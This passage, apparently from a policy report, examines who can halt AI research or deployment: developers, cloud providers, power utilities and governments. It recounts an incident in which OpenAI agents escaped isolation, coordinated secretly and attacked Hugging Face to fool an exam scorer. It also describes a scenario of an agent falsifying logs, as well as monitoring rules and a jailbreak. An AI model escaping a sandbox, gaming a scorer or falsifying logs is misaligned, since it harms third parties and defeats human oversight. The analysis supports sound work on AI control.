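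Perez raises a further objection that applies even in the easy case, which is that the phrase makes a problem of authority and evidence look like one of engineering. Technical cut-offs inside the system caused only 32 of the 241 stops in the incident study. Companies, regulators, courts and service providers caused the rest. This is partly because few systems have a built-in cut-off, so it does not show that one would be useless. Lisa Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, also find it unclear who would use the proposed switches, what they would shut off and when that would be justified.

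The other real dispute is about the harm a shutdown would do. The Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) opposes mandatory switches outright. Papernot is concerned that as businesses and public services come to depend on AI, cutting off its computing power will stop their legitimate work too. Pausing research would do less immediate damage, because hospitals and banks do not rely on unfinished experiments, but the developer would lose ground to its competitors. Vermeer thinks such incentives could keep a company from using even a simple switch. Gruetzemacher proposes preparing food, medicine and power supplies for emergency shutdowns, because leaders are more likely to order one if they expect the harm to be manageable.

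## The developer and its cloud provider

A developer can normally halt its own research faster than anyone else can. Its staff hold the passwords and keys that control its programs. They run the scheduler, the software that assigns jobs to chips, and can use it to cancel one job without disturbing the others. They can also work out which job to cancel by reading the logs, which record what each AI researcher has done. A cloud provider, the company that owns the machines and rents them out, usually sees only accounts and servers. Anyone else has to persuade one of these two companies to act.

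A developer that stops a job by mistake loses fairly little, mainly time. During training, the software regularly saves a copy of the unfinished model, called a checkpoint, and a cancelled run can resume from the latest one. AI researchers can likewise pick up from their notes and saved code. A developer can therefore stop a job first and investigate afterwards.

### Who can give the order

An engineer on call can usually cancel a single job without asking anyone senior, but the chief executive and the board decide whether to halt a whole research programme. Developers' published safety frameworks mainly cover these larger decisions, especially releases. OpenAI's board, for instance, has a Safety and Security Committee that can delay a new model's release until the company has dealt with safety concerns.

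In August 2026 OpenAI said it was drawing up clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. There is a good case for letting many people stop a run but fewer restart it. Stopping a run by mistake does little harm, but the people whose work is waiting have the most reason to restart it too early.

OpenAI has also halted internal use of a model because of its behaviour. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* describes how a model trained for long tasks failed during limited internal use in ways the company's tests had not caught. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, added monitoring of whole sequences of actions, and then restored limited access. Because use was already limited, the case is weak evidence of what a company would do with a model that most of its researchers rely on.

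### Promises to pause

According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI, the first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy set capability levels and the safeguards each one required. In that version, from September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

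Anthropic dropped that pledge on 24 February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, the company replaced a binary trigger with more flexible responses. One executive told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic (2026) said the revision would keep what had worked and make its decisions more transparent. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now centres on a safety roadmap and risk reports that outsiders review. TIME reported that the company would still delay development if its leaders believed both that it led the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

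Anthropic can cancel its jobs as easily after the change as before. But its leaders no longer have a decision made in advance and would have to argue about stopping while competitors pressed ahead, so deciding to stop could take longer. The old promise may have been weaker than it looked, though, because Anthropic itself judged whether the conditions held and could rewrite them.

In June 2026 Anthropic became the first leading developer to call for a globally coordinated way to pause, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). This call is consistent with the reason its executive gave in February, because a pause that binds everyone would not give a competitor the lead.

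### The July 2026 incident at OpenAI

The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models is the best-documented test of how quickly a developer can stop its own models. OpenAI was testing several models, mainly an internal research model that it did not intend to release, on a hard cybersecurity exam, ExploitGym. It intended the agents to work separately and without internet access, but they found ways to exchange messages and get online. They then broke into Hugging Face's systems and an application that a customer ran on Modal, a cloud platform.

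The AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research identified about 1,200 agents that used an unauthorised message board and about 700 that joined the attack. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that the agents could already produce answers to the exam. They attacked mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. Some agents refused to take part, but the others carried on.

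The dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*.

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent leaves the first message for other agents |
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees agents using the message board and the internet |
| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security incident after an outage, makes repairs and later resumes the tests |
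| 8 July | Agents regain contact with one another and the internet |
| 11 July | Agents run commands on Hugging Face's servers |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion |
| 19 July | A security alert reaches OpenAI, which begins stopping the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI links its agents to the attack |
| 23 July | Staff report all work with the research model's family shut down and its weights locked |
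| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and inference of the main model and models derived from it |
| 29 July | OpenAI shuts down one more version, which it had missed |

Detection took eight days, counted from 11 July. OpenAI began stopping the tests on the day of the alert, so the decision and the order took less than a day. Shutting down everything related to the model took another ten days. The scheduler can cancel a known job quickly, but staff also had to find other versions of the model and other work that used it.

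Hugging Face had already stopped the attack on its systems before OpenAI's halt. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's own data. The alert two days later came from separate actions, in which agents attacked OpenAI's research systems and gained full administrator control of one cluster. If the agents had not attacked those systems, OpenAI would probably have learned of its role in the Hugging Face attack later, perhaps from Hugging Face's investigation.

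OpenAI had earlier chances to act. The team that saw the agents' messages in late May did not get their significance across to the leaders who handled the July outage. Those leaders treated the outage as a security fault, and their repairs happened to wipe the message board. The tests then resumed, and the agents rebuilt the board within days. OpenAI's best monitoring did not cover these tests, and the company estimates that its current system would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach.

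The independent evidence covers only part of this history. Forlini notes that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to examine the period from 7 to 13 July, so the dates of OpenAI's response come from OpenAI's own account.

Once OpenAI understood what had happened, it halted much more than the exam. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company immediately paused the use of its leading models in research clusters for any run that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It later paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In late August its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. A developer can therefore stop much of its research within days, at least after a publicly embarrassing incident.

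### The 30-minute rule

Under OpenAI's new procedure, automated monitors examine a model's internal activity, written reasoning and tool use. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after the monitors detect something worrying. If the monitors find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the alert goes to the safety, security and research teams, which must pause the activity unless they can rule out a false alarm within another 30 minutes.

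The rule settles in advance what happens when nobody is sure. Toyota's assembly lines have long had a similar rule, under which nobody has to prove that a fault is serious enough to justify stopping. A worker who sees a fault pulls a cord, a team leader comes over, and the line stops unless the leader clears the problem before the car reaches the end of the workstation.

If both time limits are met, the pause comes about an hour after the first worrying signal. That would be fast enough in the invented example above, where copying the weights took more than two hours. But the hour begins only when the monitors detect something. OpenAI already acted quickly on its alert of 19 July, so the rule would have changed little that month without an earlier warning.

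People also still have to carry out the pause. OpenAI writes that the teams are "expected to" pause the activity, so someone could hesitate. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists four automated layers of checks before the human response. The company eventually aims to make shutdown fully automatic in severe cases, which would remove the second half-hour. An automatic system would also stop more harmless work, but that work could resume from checkpoints with little lost.

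OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing used for the inference being monitored. The requirement applies to training and tests that involve tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, the second model in the July incident. For Astra, a more capable model, it applies to all inference with tools.

### Reasons to carry on and reasons to stop

A developer that rents chips generally pays for them whether or not it uses them. At an assumed price of $2 an hour for each H100-equivalent, leaving a campus the size of New Carlisle idle for two weeks would waste about $550 million. But if only research halts, the developer can use many of the chips to serve customers, and may even earn more that month. The larger cost comes later, from the delay to its next model.

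That makes some halts much easier than others. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that OpenAI still expected to ship new models soon after its slowdown, and that the pause affected later releases. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that getting safety right mattered more than any company's momentum. It would be harder to act on that view if it meant stopping the model that brings in most of the revenue.

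Managers who have already spent months and money on a training run may also want to finish it for that reason alone, even though halting it would not change what they have spent. Checkpoints weaken this reason for continuing, since a paused run keeps most of its value.

Competition is harder to deal with. Axios describes the developers' position as a prisoner's dilemma in which all of them might be safer if they all slowed down, but any one that slows alone risks losing to the others. American developers and officials also fear falling behind China. Automated research makes the problem worse, because a developer whose AI researchers speed up its progress loses more ground with each week of a halt.

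In July 2026, employees of the leading developers released an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", warning that automated research might advance beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results. The letter had 1,224 signatures the day after its release, according to *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* in Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi, which gives the full text. The signatories wrote that each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing such research, but did not call for a slowdown yet.

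By one count that thezvi quotes, which uses rough staff totals from LinkedIn, the letter's signatories made up 9.8% of Anthropic's employees, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. Senior people signed in larger proportions, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter. The signatories addressed their request to the government and did not threaten to stop work, though staff who could leave for a competitor can put real pressure on an employer. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns of extinction from AI, thought the letter understated the danger.

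Liability is another reason to stop. A company whose agents break into someone else's computers can be sued, and its legal position is worse if it knew of the danger and carried on. Laws can also make a company's own promises binding. Under California's SB 53, passed in 2025, a large developer that breaks its published safety framework risks a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. That fine is small next to the cost of a long halt, and the law may encourage developers to promise less. Damage to a company's reputation could cost it more than the fine, since businesses that give AI agents access to their systems need to trust the supplier.

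Amodei's proposals of November 2026 are meant to change what competitors can do. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but says Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed that safe AI was possible. The essay outlines a law that would require risk assessment, testing and auditing, place evaluators inside companies, limit the use of AI systems to improve their own successors, and control the general pace of development. Under those limits, a developer would have to wait before using a new leading model to help build the next one. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself* (2026) puts the recommended wait at 60 to 90 days.

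Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait for itself. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, argues that this is far too short, and assumes for illustration that six more generations of Claude would follow once self-improvement takes off. Six 14-day waits would total 84 days, while six waits of the 60 to 90 days Amodei recommends for everyone would total 360 to 540. During each wait, the previous model can continue doing research. The difference gives some idea of how long a developer thinks it can wait if others don't.

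Anthropic's other step, which went further, was to delay the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It said it would extend the delay if its safety work was not ready. No incident had prompted this, according to Amodei, and the company used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Its shares had fallen below their initial price the week before, but rose about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement. There was no immediate sign that investors punish this kind of caution, though one morning's trading is weak evidence. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports a chilly reception for the proposed law outside Anthropic.

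### What the cloud provider can do

If the developer can't or won't stop the research, the cloud provider has its own ways to stop it. It can suspend the developer's account, which blocks new logins and new jobs, though shutting down machines already running may take a separate order. It can cut the machines' connection to the outside world, which keeps a model from sending out its weights or attacking anyone, but a training run can continue inside the building. If the provider also cuts the links between the chips, the run stops.

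If the provider powers down the racks that hold the chips, everything running on them stops and the contents of the chips' memory are lost, including any evidence of what the model was doing. The weights on disk survive, so the developer can start again if it gets its account back or has a copy elsewhere. On a campus with a single tenant, the provider can cut the power without disrupting other customers, but in an ordinary cloud region it first has to work out which customers are using which machines.

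These controls matter most when the developer has lost its own. OpenAI's agents gained administrator control of a research cluster in July, and a more capable model might use such access to lock out the staff. The provider could still stop the machines, because its controls normally work at a level below the developer's accounts. This fallback fails if the model has also broken into the provider's systems, and it doesn't exist if the developer owns its machines and has no provider, as with Meta at Prometheus.

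### What contracts allow and confidentiality hides

Standard cloud contracts give the provider wide powers to suspend customers. Amazon's customer agreement, for example, lets the company suspend a customer immediately on notice if it determines that the customer's use poses a security risk to its services or to anyone else. That would easily cover an agent that attacks other companies, but probably not research that advances very fast while staying on the rented machines, however dangerous the resulting model. Large developers negotiate their own contracts, which are mostly secret and may limit the provider's power to suspend them.

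In January 2021, Amazon used this power against a whole company, the social network Parler. It gave Parler about a day's notice before suspending it for failing to deal with posts that encouraged violence. Parler went offline, but came back about a month later with another host.

A cloud provider knows much less about a developer's work than the developer does. It can see how many chips a customer uses, how much electricity those chips draw and how much data enters and leaves. These patterns can help distinguish a large training run from inference. But the provider normally doesn't read the code, the logs or the model's reasoning. Amazon has designed its newer servers so that its own staff cannot log in to them and read a customer's data in memory. Customers want this protection, and a developer especially needs it if its provider also builds competing models.

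A case at Microsoft shows how slowly a provider can act without such access. In August 2025 *The Guardian* reported that an Israeli military intelligence unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft said it relied on its own business records, such as accounts and emails, and did not look at the customer's content. It disabled some of the unit's services seven weeks after the first report. By then, according to the newspaper, the unit had moved the data elsewhere.

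A provider is therefore most likely to learn of a misaligned model from the developer, or from a victim who traces an attack to the provider's network. Providers also have a commercial reason to wait for strong evidence before acting. A leading developer may be one of their largest customers, and Amazon and Google have invested billions of dollars in Anthropic.

### Attempts to regulate through the cloud

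Several proposals in 2024 would have given cloud providers a formal role. *Governing Through the Cloud*, by Lennart Heim and colleagues, argued that providers could keep records of large customers, check what those customers reported and help enforce the rules without reading customers' data. In January of that year the US Department of Commerce proposed that American providers verify the identity of foreign customers and report when one trained a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks. The proposal did not cover American developers.

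California's SB 1047 came closest to regulating the power to halt AI work. It would have required companies that run large computing clusters to check who was renting enough capacity to train a very large model, and to be able to promptly shut down everything such a customer was running. Developers would have needed a similar ability for models under their control. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

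In January 2025 President Trump revoked the executive order behind the Department of Commerce's proposed rule on reporting AI training, before the department had finalized it. Lawmakers then turned mainly to the developers. SB 53 requires them to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but it omits SB 1047's customer checks and shutdown requirement. GovAI notes that companies' own frameworks served as a foundation for this law, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. Lawmakers had therefore already built on developers' promises when Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause.

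### Anthropic and its several providers

Anthropic rents compute from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceXAI, so no single provider can stop all its work. If Amazon cut off New Carlisle, which has 818,000 H100-equivalents, Anthropic would still have the 276,000 at Colossus 1, its share of Colossus 2, and whatever it rents from Google and Microsoft.

Colossus 1 alone would be enough for a large research effort. Under the earlier assumptions, it could run about 166,000 AI researchers and leave about 243,000 H100-equivalents for experiments and training. A training run the size of Grok 4's would take about 60 days on that remaining capacity, compared with the 24 days calculated earlier for New Carlisle. If SpaceXAI refused instead, Anthropic would keep New Carlisle and lose less.

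But the remaining sites also serve customers, so Anthropic would have to take chips away from them to keep its research at the old level. It might do that for a few weeks but is unlikely to do it for a year. If it protected its customers instead, a refusal by one large provider could cut research by more than that provider's share of the chips.

The effect of a provider's refusal also depends on the type of work. Anthropic can move automated researchers to another provider fastest, because Amazon, Google and Microsoft already run Claude in their own data centres. Experiments can follow once Anthropic has copied the data and adapted the code, since Amazon's and Google's chips need different software from Nvidia's. A large training run is the hardest to move, because other work probably already occupies any campus big enough for it. A refusal by the provider hosting the run could delay it for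 weeks. If the latest checkpoint were only on that provider's disks, Anthropic would also have to go back to an older one.

A single provider's refusal to run a misaligned model does much less to contain it when the developer rents from several providers. Amazon could stop every copy on its own machines while others kept running at Google or in Memphis. To stop them all, the providers would have to act at about the same time, and each would need to know which workloads used the model. Anthropic is the only company with accounts at all of them, so it could order the full halt itself if it still controlled those accounts. A provider may still have some influence over models running outside its own machines. Amazon reportedly played a part in the June 2026 government order under which Anthropic withdrew two models.

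## Cutting the electricity

If neither the developer nor its cloud provider stops a misaligned model, someone could still try to cut off its electricity. Chips stop within a fraction of a second when they lose power, whatever the model is doing. But a utility can normally cut only the grid connection, and most data centres have batteries and generators to keep them running without it.

### From the grid to the chip

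Power reaches a large data centre over high-voltage transmission lines. A grid operator, such as PJM in all or part of 13 eastern states, balances supply and demand across a region and instructs the companies on its network. A utility usually owns the lines and operates the circuit breakers, switches that can interrupt the current. A substation at or near the site lowers the voltage. Inside the building, power passes through an uninterruptible power supply (UPS), which has batteries that take over when the grid falters, and then goes to the racks.

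| Where someone cuts the power | Who can do it | What keeps running, and for how long |
|---|---|---|
| Transmission line | Utility, often on the grid operator's instruction | The whole site, on batteries and then generators, until the fuel runs out |
| Site substation | Utility or data centre operator, depending on who owns it | The same |
| Generators, with the grid already off | Data centre operator | The racks, on batteries, typically for some minutes |
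| Between the UPS and the racks | Data centre operator | Only racks with their own batteries, for minutes at most |
| One rack | Data centre operator or the company that runs the machines | Every other rack |

*Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*, by NERC, which sets reliability standards for North American grids, describes how backup power takes over. Some buildings have large battery backup units (UPSs) that each supply 2 to 5 MW, while others have small ones of 3 or 4 kW in the racks. The batteries only have to last until the diesel generators start. A third design uses a heavy flywheel to keep a generator turning until its engine is running.

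Sites commonly store enough diesel to run for a day or two. The model in the invented example above needed little more than two hours to copy out its weights, so cutting grid power alone would shut the site down far too late. Refuelling is a weak point, though, because a site with New Carlisle's 1,037 MW of IT power would burn about 6.7 million litres a day at 0.27 litres per kilowatt-hour, or more than 220 tanker loads. Police could stop such a site within days, but not within hours, by blocking the road.

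Two accidents in northern Virginia show how readily data centres disconnect from the grid. In one, on 10 July 2024, a faulty lightning arrester short-circuited a transmission line. The fault and the automatic attempts to restore the line caused six voltage dips in 82 seconds. Controls at many data centres count such dips and, after three in a minute, typically move the building to backup power until someone switches it back by hand. About 1,500 MW of data centre load left the grid, and most of it stayed off for hours. NERC found that the utility's equipment had not disconnected any of this load.

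On 22 July 2026 a conductor pulled loose on another line. When the first data centres switched to backup power, the voltage rose, which caused others to disconnect from the grid too. According to PJM, about 3,800 MW of load disconnected in total, nearly as much as the IT power of the five largest AI sites combined. Wharton (2026) reports in *Dominion Load Transfer Event* that the customers returned to the grid within 30 minutes.

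Sites built for large training runs may have less backup power, because a run that loses power can resume from a checkpoint. A grid cut might therefore stop some of them immediately.

### The Brown University paper

*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Brown University's Climate Solutions Lab, concludes that neither federal nor state officials in the US could both quickly and lawfully cut the power to stop an AI system that had escaped human control. The paper treats disconnection from the grid as the last of six responses because it is the costliest and least precise.

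| Response | Who acts | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Detect and monitor | Developer, or the company using the model | The AI hides its activity, or nobody is watching closely |
| 2. Disconnect the network and cancel passwords voluntarily | Developer, cloud provider | The AI has accounts nobody knows about |
| 3. Shut down the model | Developer | Copies run on machines the developer does not control |
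| 4. Shut down the facility | Data centre operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised |
| 5. Force a network disconnection | Internet carriers and exchanges, data centre operator | Someone misses a connection, or the legal powers prove unsuitable |
| 6. Disconnect the grid | Utility, grid operator, government | Backup power takes over, or the AI uses computers abroad |

Cutting the electricity is the last response and matters only if the others fail. According to Colgan and colleagues, they could fail because the developer is unwilling to act, because it is unable to, because the AI has turned the developer's own passwords and monitoring against it, or because people cannot agree in time that they have lost control. A capable system could cause all four failures by deceiving or threatening the people in charge, so it would be wrong to treat them as independent.

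The paper's case for a power cut concerns a moderately dangerous system that runs on identifiable hardware and that no developer can shut down. In a civilisational emergency, officials might disregard the legal obstacles anyway. Cutting the power is unlikely to work if an agent can set itself up elsewhere before anyone detects it and orders a shutdown.

In one example, a mid-sized firm licenses a leading model, trains it further for commercial cyber operations and runs it in rented space in a data centre. The licence gives the original developer no control over the resulting agent. Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals and utilities, and creates new passwords for itself. It then starts to extract payments disguised as consulting fees. The firm's monitoring shows nothing wrong because the agent falsifies the logs.

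The main obstacle to cutting the power is legal, according to Heatmap News' *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue AI* (2026). Electricity law does not provide for urgently disconnecting an industrial site because its computers are harming people thousands of miles away. Utilities can commonly disconnect a customer without notice if the wiring is dangerous, but this power probably would not cover dangerous software.

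Colgan and colleagues identify five reasons a shutdown order could fail, including the difficulty of finding the agent's hardware, legal and institutional uncertainties, and on-site backup power, which kept data centres running when they lost grid power in two recent events. The paper deals with models in use, which can run at many small, inconspicuous sites. Automated research would be easier to find if it depended on large training runs.

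If the companies involved will not act, the authors think the realistic option is a court order, and that cutting grid power is a weak fallback at best. A court can order the data centre's operator to shut down, and the operator controls the generators and batteries as well as the main supply. Getting the order takes time, though, and the agent might copy itself in the meantime. An American federal judge can issue a temporary restraining order within hours, even without hearing the other side, but someone must first identify the right defendant and persuade the judge that there is a legal basis for the order.

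Colgan and colleagues also criticise current policy proposals for specifying who would decide to stop a system but not how anyone would carry out the decision. Bills that would let officials order a shutdown could have the same gap.

The example makes a grid cut look more necessary than it probably would be. The data centre's operator could switch off the firm's racks without a court order, and would have good reason to do so once investigators had traced the hospital attacks to its building. Cutting the building's grid supply would matter only if the operator refused, could not be reached or had lost control of its systems. The legal finding is stronger, because it does not depend on the example.

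### Powers made for electricity shortages

American authorities have some emergency powers over data centres' electricity, but lawmakers designed them to prevent blackouts. Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act lets the energy secretary order companies to generate, deliver or transmit electricity in an emergency, such as a sudden rise in demand or a shortage of generating capacity.

On 18 May 2026, during unusually hot weather, the secretary authorised PJM to make data centres and other large customers run their backup generators. Gibson Dunn's *DOE's Emergency Order Signals New Role for Data Centers' Backup Power* (2026) explains that PJM could do this only as a last resort, before or during the most serious level of energy emergency, when rolling blackouts may occur. The order lasted three days and followed similar ones in January. *US Energy Dept tells data centers to use backup generators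 during heatwave* (Hale, 2026) reports that in July the department told East Coast data centres to do the same, to free grid power for residents' air conditioning.

Such orders relieve the grid but leave the computing running. If a site that draws 100 MW switches to its own generators, the grid has 100 MW more for homes, and the chips still have all the power they need.

Texas has a stronger power under SB 6, passed in June 2025, which covers customers with a demand of 75 MW or more. The state's utility commission can order them to reduce their load or disconnect when the grid is under stress, according to Troutman Pepper Locke's *Federal and State Policymakers Target AI Data Centers* (2026). The aim is to keep homes and hospitals supplied, in a state where a winter blackout killed many people in 2021. The law would give officials no grounds to disconnect a misaligned model on a mild day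 with plenty of spare power. Even after a lawful disconnection, the site could still run on its generators.

AI Now Institute's *Infrastructure Risk* recommends that cities reserve the right to shut off a data centre's electricity temporarily if residents' supply is at risk, but notes that cities may need the cooperation of utilities or state commissions. A Senate bill would explicitly allow states to make limits on power use a condition of grid service. In October, however, federal regulators rejected a plan to make data centres bear more of the burden in shortages, according to Kyrylenko (2026), in *Federal Regulators Block Data-center Power Restrictions as Grid Faces Blackout Emergency*.

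Grid authorities are working to keep data centres connected during brief faults, because sudden transfers to backup power can destabilise the grid. Patel (2026) reports in *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* that NERC and PJM each sent proposals to federal regulators in November.

Draft rules that Wharton presented in August could help someone who wants to halt an AI system. Under the rules, NERC would register the owner and operator of every site of at least 50 MW with a connection of at least 100 kilovolts. That would make it easier to tell who controls large sites, though small ones would still go unregistered.

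### Sites with their own power plants

A utility cannot cut power to a data centre that generates all its own electricity. Colossus 2, with 1,246 MW of IT power, comes close to this because it relies on the gas turbines in Southaven. The same company controls the turbines and the chips. Bode, a technology writer, describes an April 2026 lawsuit in which civil rights and environmental groups argue that the company failed to get the necessary permits for 57 turbines. A court could order the company to stop the turbines, but a pollution case can take months or years.

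A data center that generates only part of its own power can still run many of its chips after losing the grid. In 2025 the builders of Stargate Abilene planned about 360 MW of on-site gas turbines. After allowing for cooling, that might power two-fifths of the site's current 824 MW of IT equipment. Those chips would provide roughly 400,000 H100-equivalents, more than all of Colossus 1.

A utility can sometimes cut off a data centre even if it has a dedicated power plant. According to an article reproduced by the AI Incident Database, a Louisiana utility plans three gas plants, totalling about 2,260 MW, for a huge Meta data centre. Because the utility will own the plants and the lines, it could still disconnect Meta. Microsoft has contracted for the output of a reactor at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania. The 835 MW reactor is expected to restart by 2028, according to Reason's *Data Centers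 Use Lots of Electricity* (2026). Its power will travel over the shared grid, so shutting down the reactor would not turn off any particular data centre, but a utility could still disconnect one.

Two bills introduced in early 2026 would encourage or require data centres to get their power off the grid. The DATA Act would exempt electricity suppliers from federal regulation if they stay off the grid. The GRID Act, which aims to protect households from higher electricity costs, would require new data centres of 20 MW or more to get their power elsewhere and give existing ones ten years to do the same. If either bill became law, fewer data centres would depend on a connection that a utility could cut.

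An outsider's best option at such a site, short of a physical attack on the power supply, is to cut off the fuel. Gas turbines stop soon after someone closes the pipeline, unless they can also burn stored diesel. But the pipeline company, like a utility, would need a legal reason to cut off a paying customer.

Off-grid sites are also more sensitive to sudden changes in load, which affects how their own operators can shut them down. *Dark Gigawatts*, by occamedge, describes a system modelled by Vertiv, a maker of power equipment, in which batteries absorb sudden changes within seconds and spare turbines respond over minutes. If the load on the generators changed by more than about 1% a second, their protective equipment would treat the change as a fault and disconnect the load. At that rate, an orderly shutdown of the whole site would take about 100 seconds. An instant stop could also cut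 power to the cooling pumps, though the operator might accept that if a dangerous model were running.

### What a cut could damage

In an ordinary cloud region, the same building may serve hospitals, banks and an AI developer. In July 2022 a heatwave disabled both data centres of Guy's and St Thomas' hospitals in London, and staff had to work on paper and postpone operations. Those were the hospitals' own computers, but cutting power to a cloud region could do similar harm to many hospitals at once. Customers with backup systems in another region would be less affected, but a misaligned model might also keep running if its developer had made the same arrangement.

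An abrupt power cut can corrupt files that the machines are writing, and some hardware may fail to restart. Chips are most likely to overheat if they keep running on batteries after the cooling has stopped. They normally slow down or switch off before they burn out, so most of the hardware should survive.

The grid can probably cope with losing one campus. After the July 2026 transfer, PJM brought the imbalance between supply and demand back within limits in nine minutes, and New Carlisle's IT power is just over a quarter of the load that left the grid that morning. Cutting off many large sites at once would be riskier, because voltage and frequency rise when a large load disconnects.

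Cutting the power could make the halt less reliable, because it erases evidence in the machines' memory that investigators need to determine whether the model copied its weights or started jobs elsewhere. If the danger comes from what the model sends out, the operator can disconnect it from the network first, save the evidence and then turn off the power. That delay makes sense only if the operator is confident that it has found every connection.

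### Who makes the cut

A data centre's own operator can cut the power far better than a utility can. Its staff can turn off selected racks, leave the cooling running and keep the generators from starting. They can also open the breakers by hand and lock them open, which prevents a model that has taken over the building's software from switching the power back on. If the staff know which racks to turn off, they may need only a few minutes.

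Geman (2026), in *OpenAI pledges data center power cuts*, reports that OpenAI has promised to cut demand by up to a gigawatt at its planned campus in Effingham County, Georgia, when the grid needs relief. The company intends to agree with utilities on the size, speed and length of the cuts. If it makes them by slowing or stopping chips, its staff will gain experience of powering down much of a campus, but they will learn little about halting a model if it switches to generators or batteries instead.

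A utility can cut grid power to a site by opening its own breakers, even if the operator refuses to act or a model has taken over the operator's systems. At a site with full backup, though, someone still has to get inside to stop the generators, or cut off their fuel supply and wait for them to run out.

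## Government orders to stop

A government seldom controls the machines that run an AI model, so it has to order a developer, a cloud provider or a utility to act, and the order needs a legal basis. In June 2026 the US government gave such an order to Anthropic, which withdrew its two newest models worldwide within hours. Those models were already on sale. Most laws and bills that would let a government stop an AI system also concern models on sale, and they are poorly suited to research that a developer does internally.

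### The order of 12 June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Fable 5, the public version, had filters that redirected risky requests to an older model, Opus 4.8. Mythos 5 had fewer filters, and Anthropic offered it only to selected organisations for defensive work.

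Three days later, at 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The letter required a licence for any export of the two models and treated access by a foreign national as an export, even if that person worked for Anthropic in the United States. The Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that the letter threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties". Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for all customers but kept its other models available. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said the company would comply but called the order a misunderstanding.

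Some organisations also kept access to an earlier version, Mythos Preview. According to The Next Web's *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*, these included the American companies Cisco and Dragos, while the EU's cybersecurity agency lost the access it had expected. The order did not appear to rule on individual organisations, so Anthropic had to decide which ones could keep the model.

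The government lifted the order in two steps. On 26 June, a second letter allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the list covered more than 100 companies and federal agencies. Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

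The case shows that a government can remove a model from public use in an evening, but the conditions were about as easy as they could be. Anthropic is an American company, controlled every customer account, was preparing to sell shares to the public, and obeyed the order even though it disagreed with it.

### The dispute over the reason

In the letter, Lutnick wrote that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models. Officials gave Anthropic a more specific reason in conversation: someone had found a jailbreak, a way to get a model to do things its safeguards should block. Researchers at Amazon had prompted Fable 5 into identifying several software flaws. In one case it also wrote code that showed how to exploit that flaw.

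David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, said the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic export limits tied to suspected Chinese access* quotes a post in which Sacks said the government imposed the restriction "reluctantly". The administration considered the jailbreak serious enough to make a cyber weapon usable.

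Anthropic considered the problem minor, and its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models could find the same flaws and that every model the company tested, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. If so, withdrawing Fable 5 took very little away from attackers. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had helped test Fable 5 before its release and had approved it.

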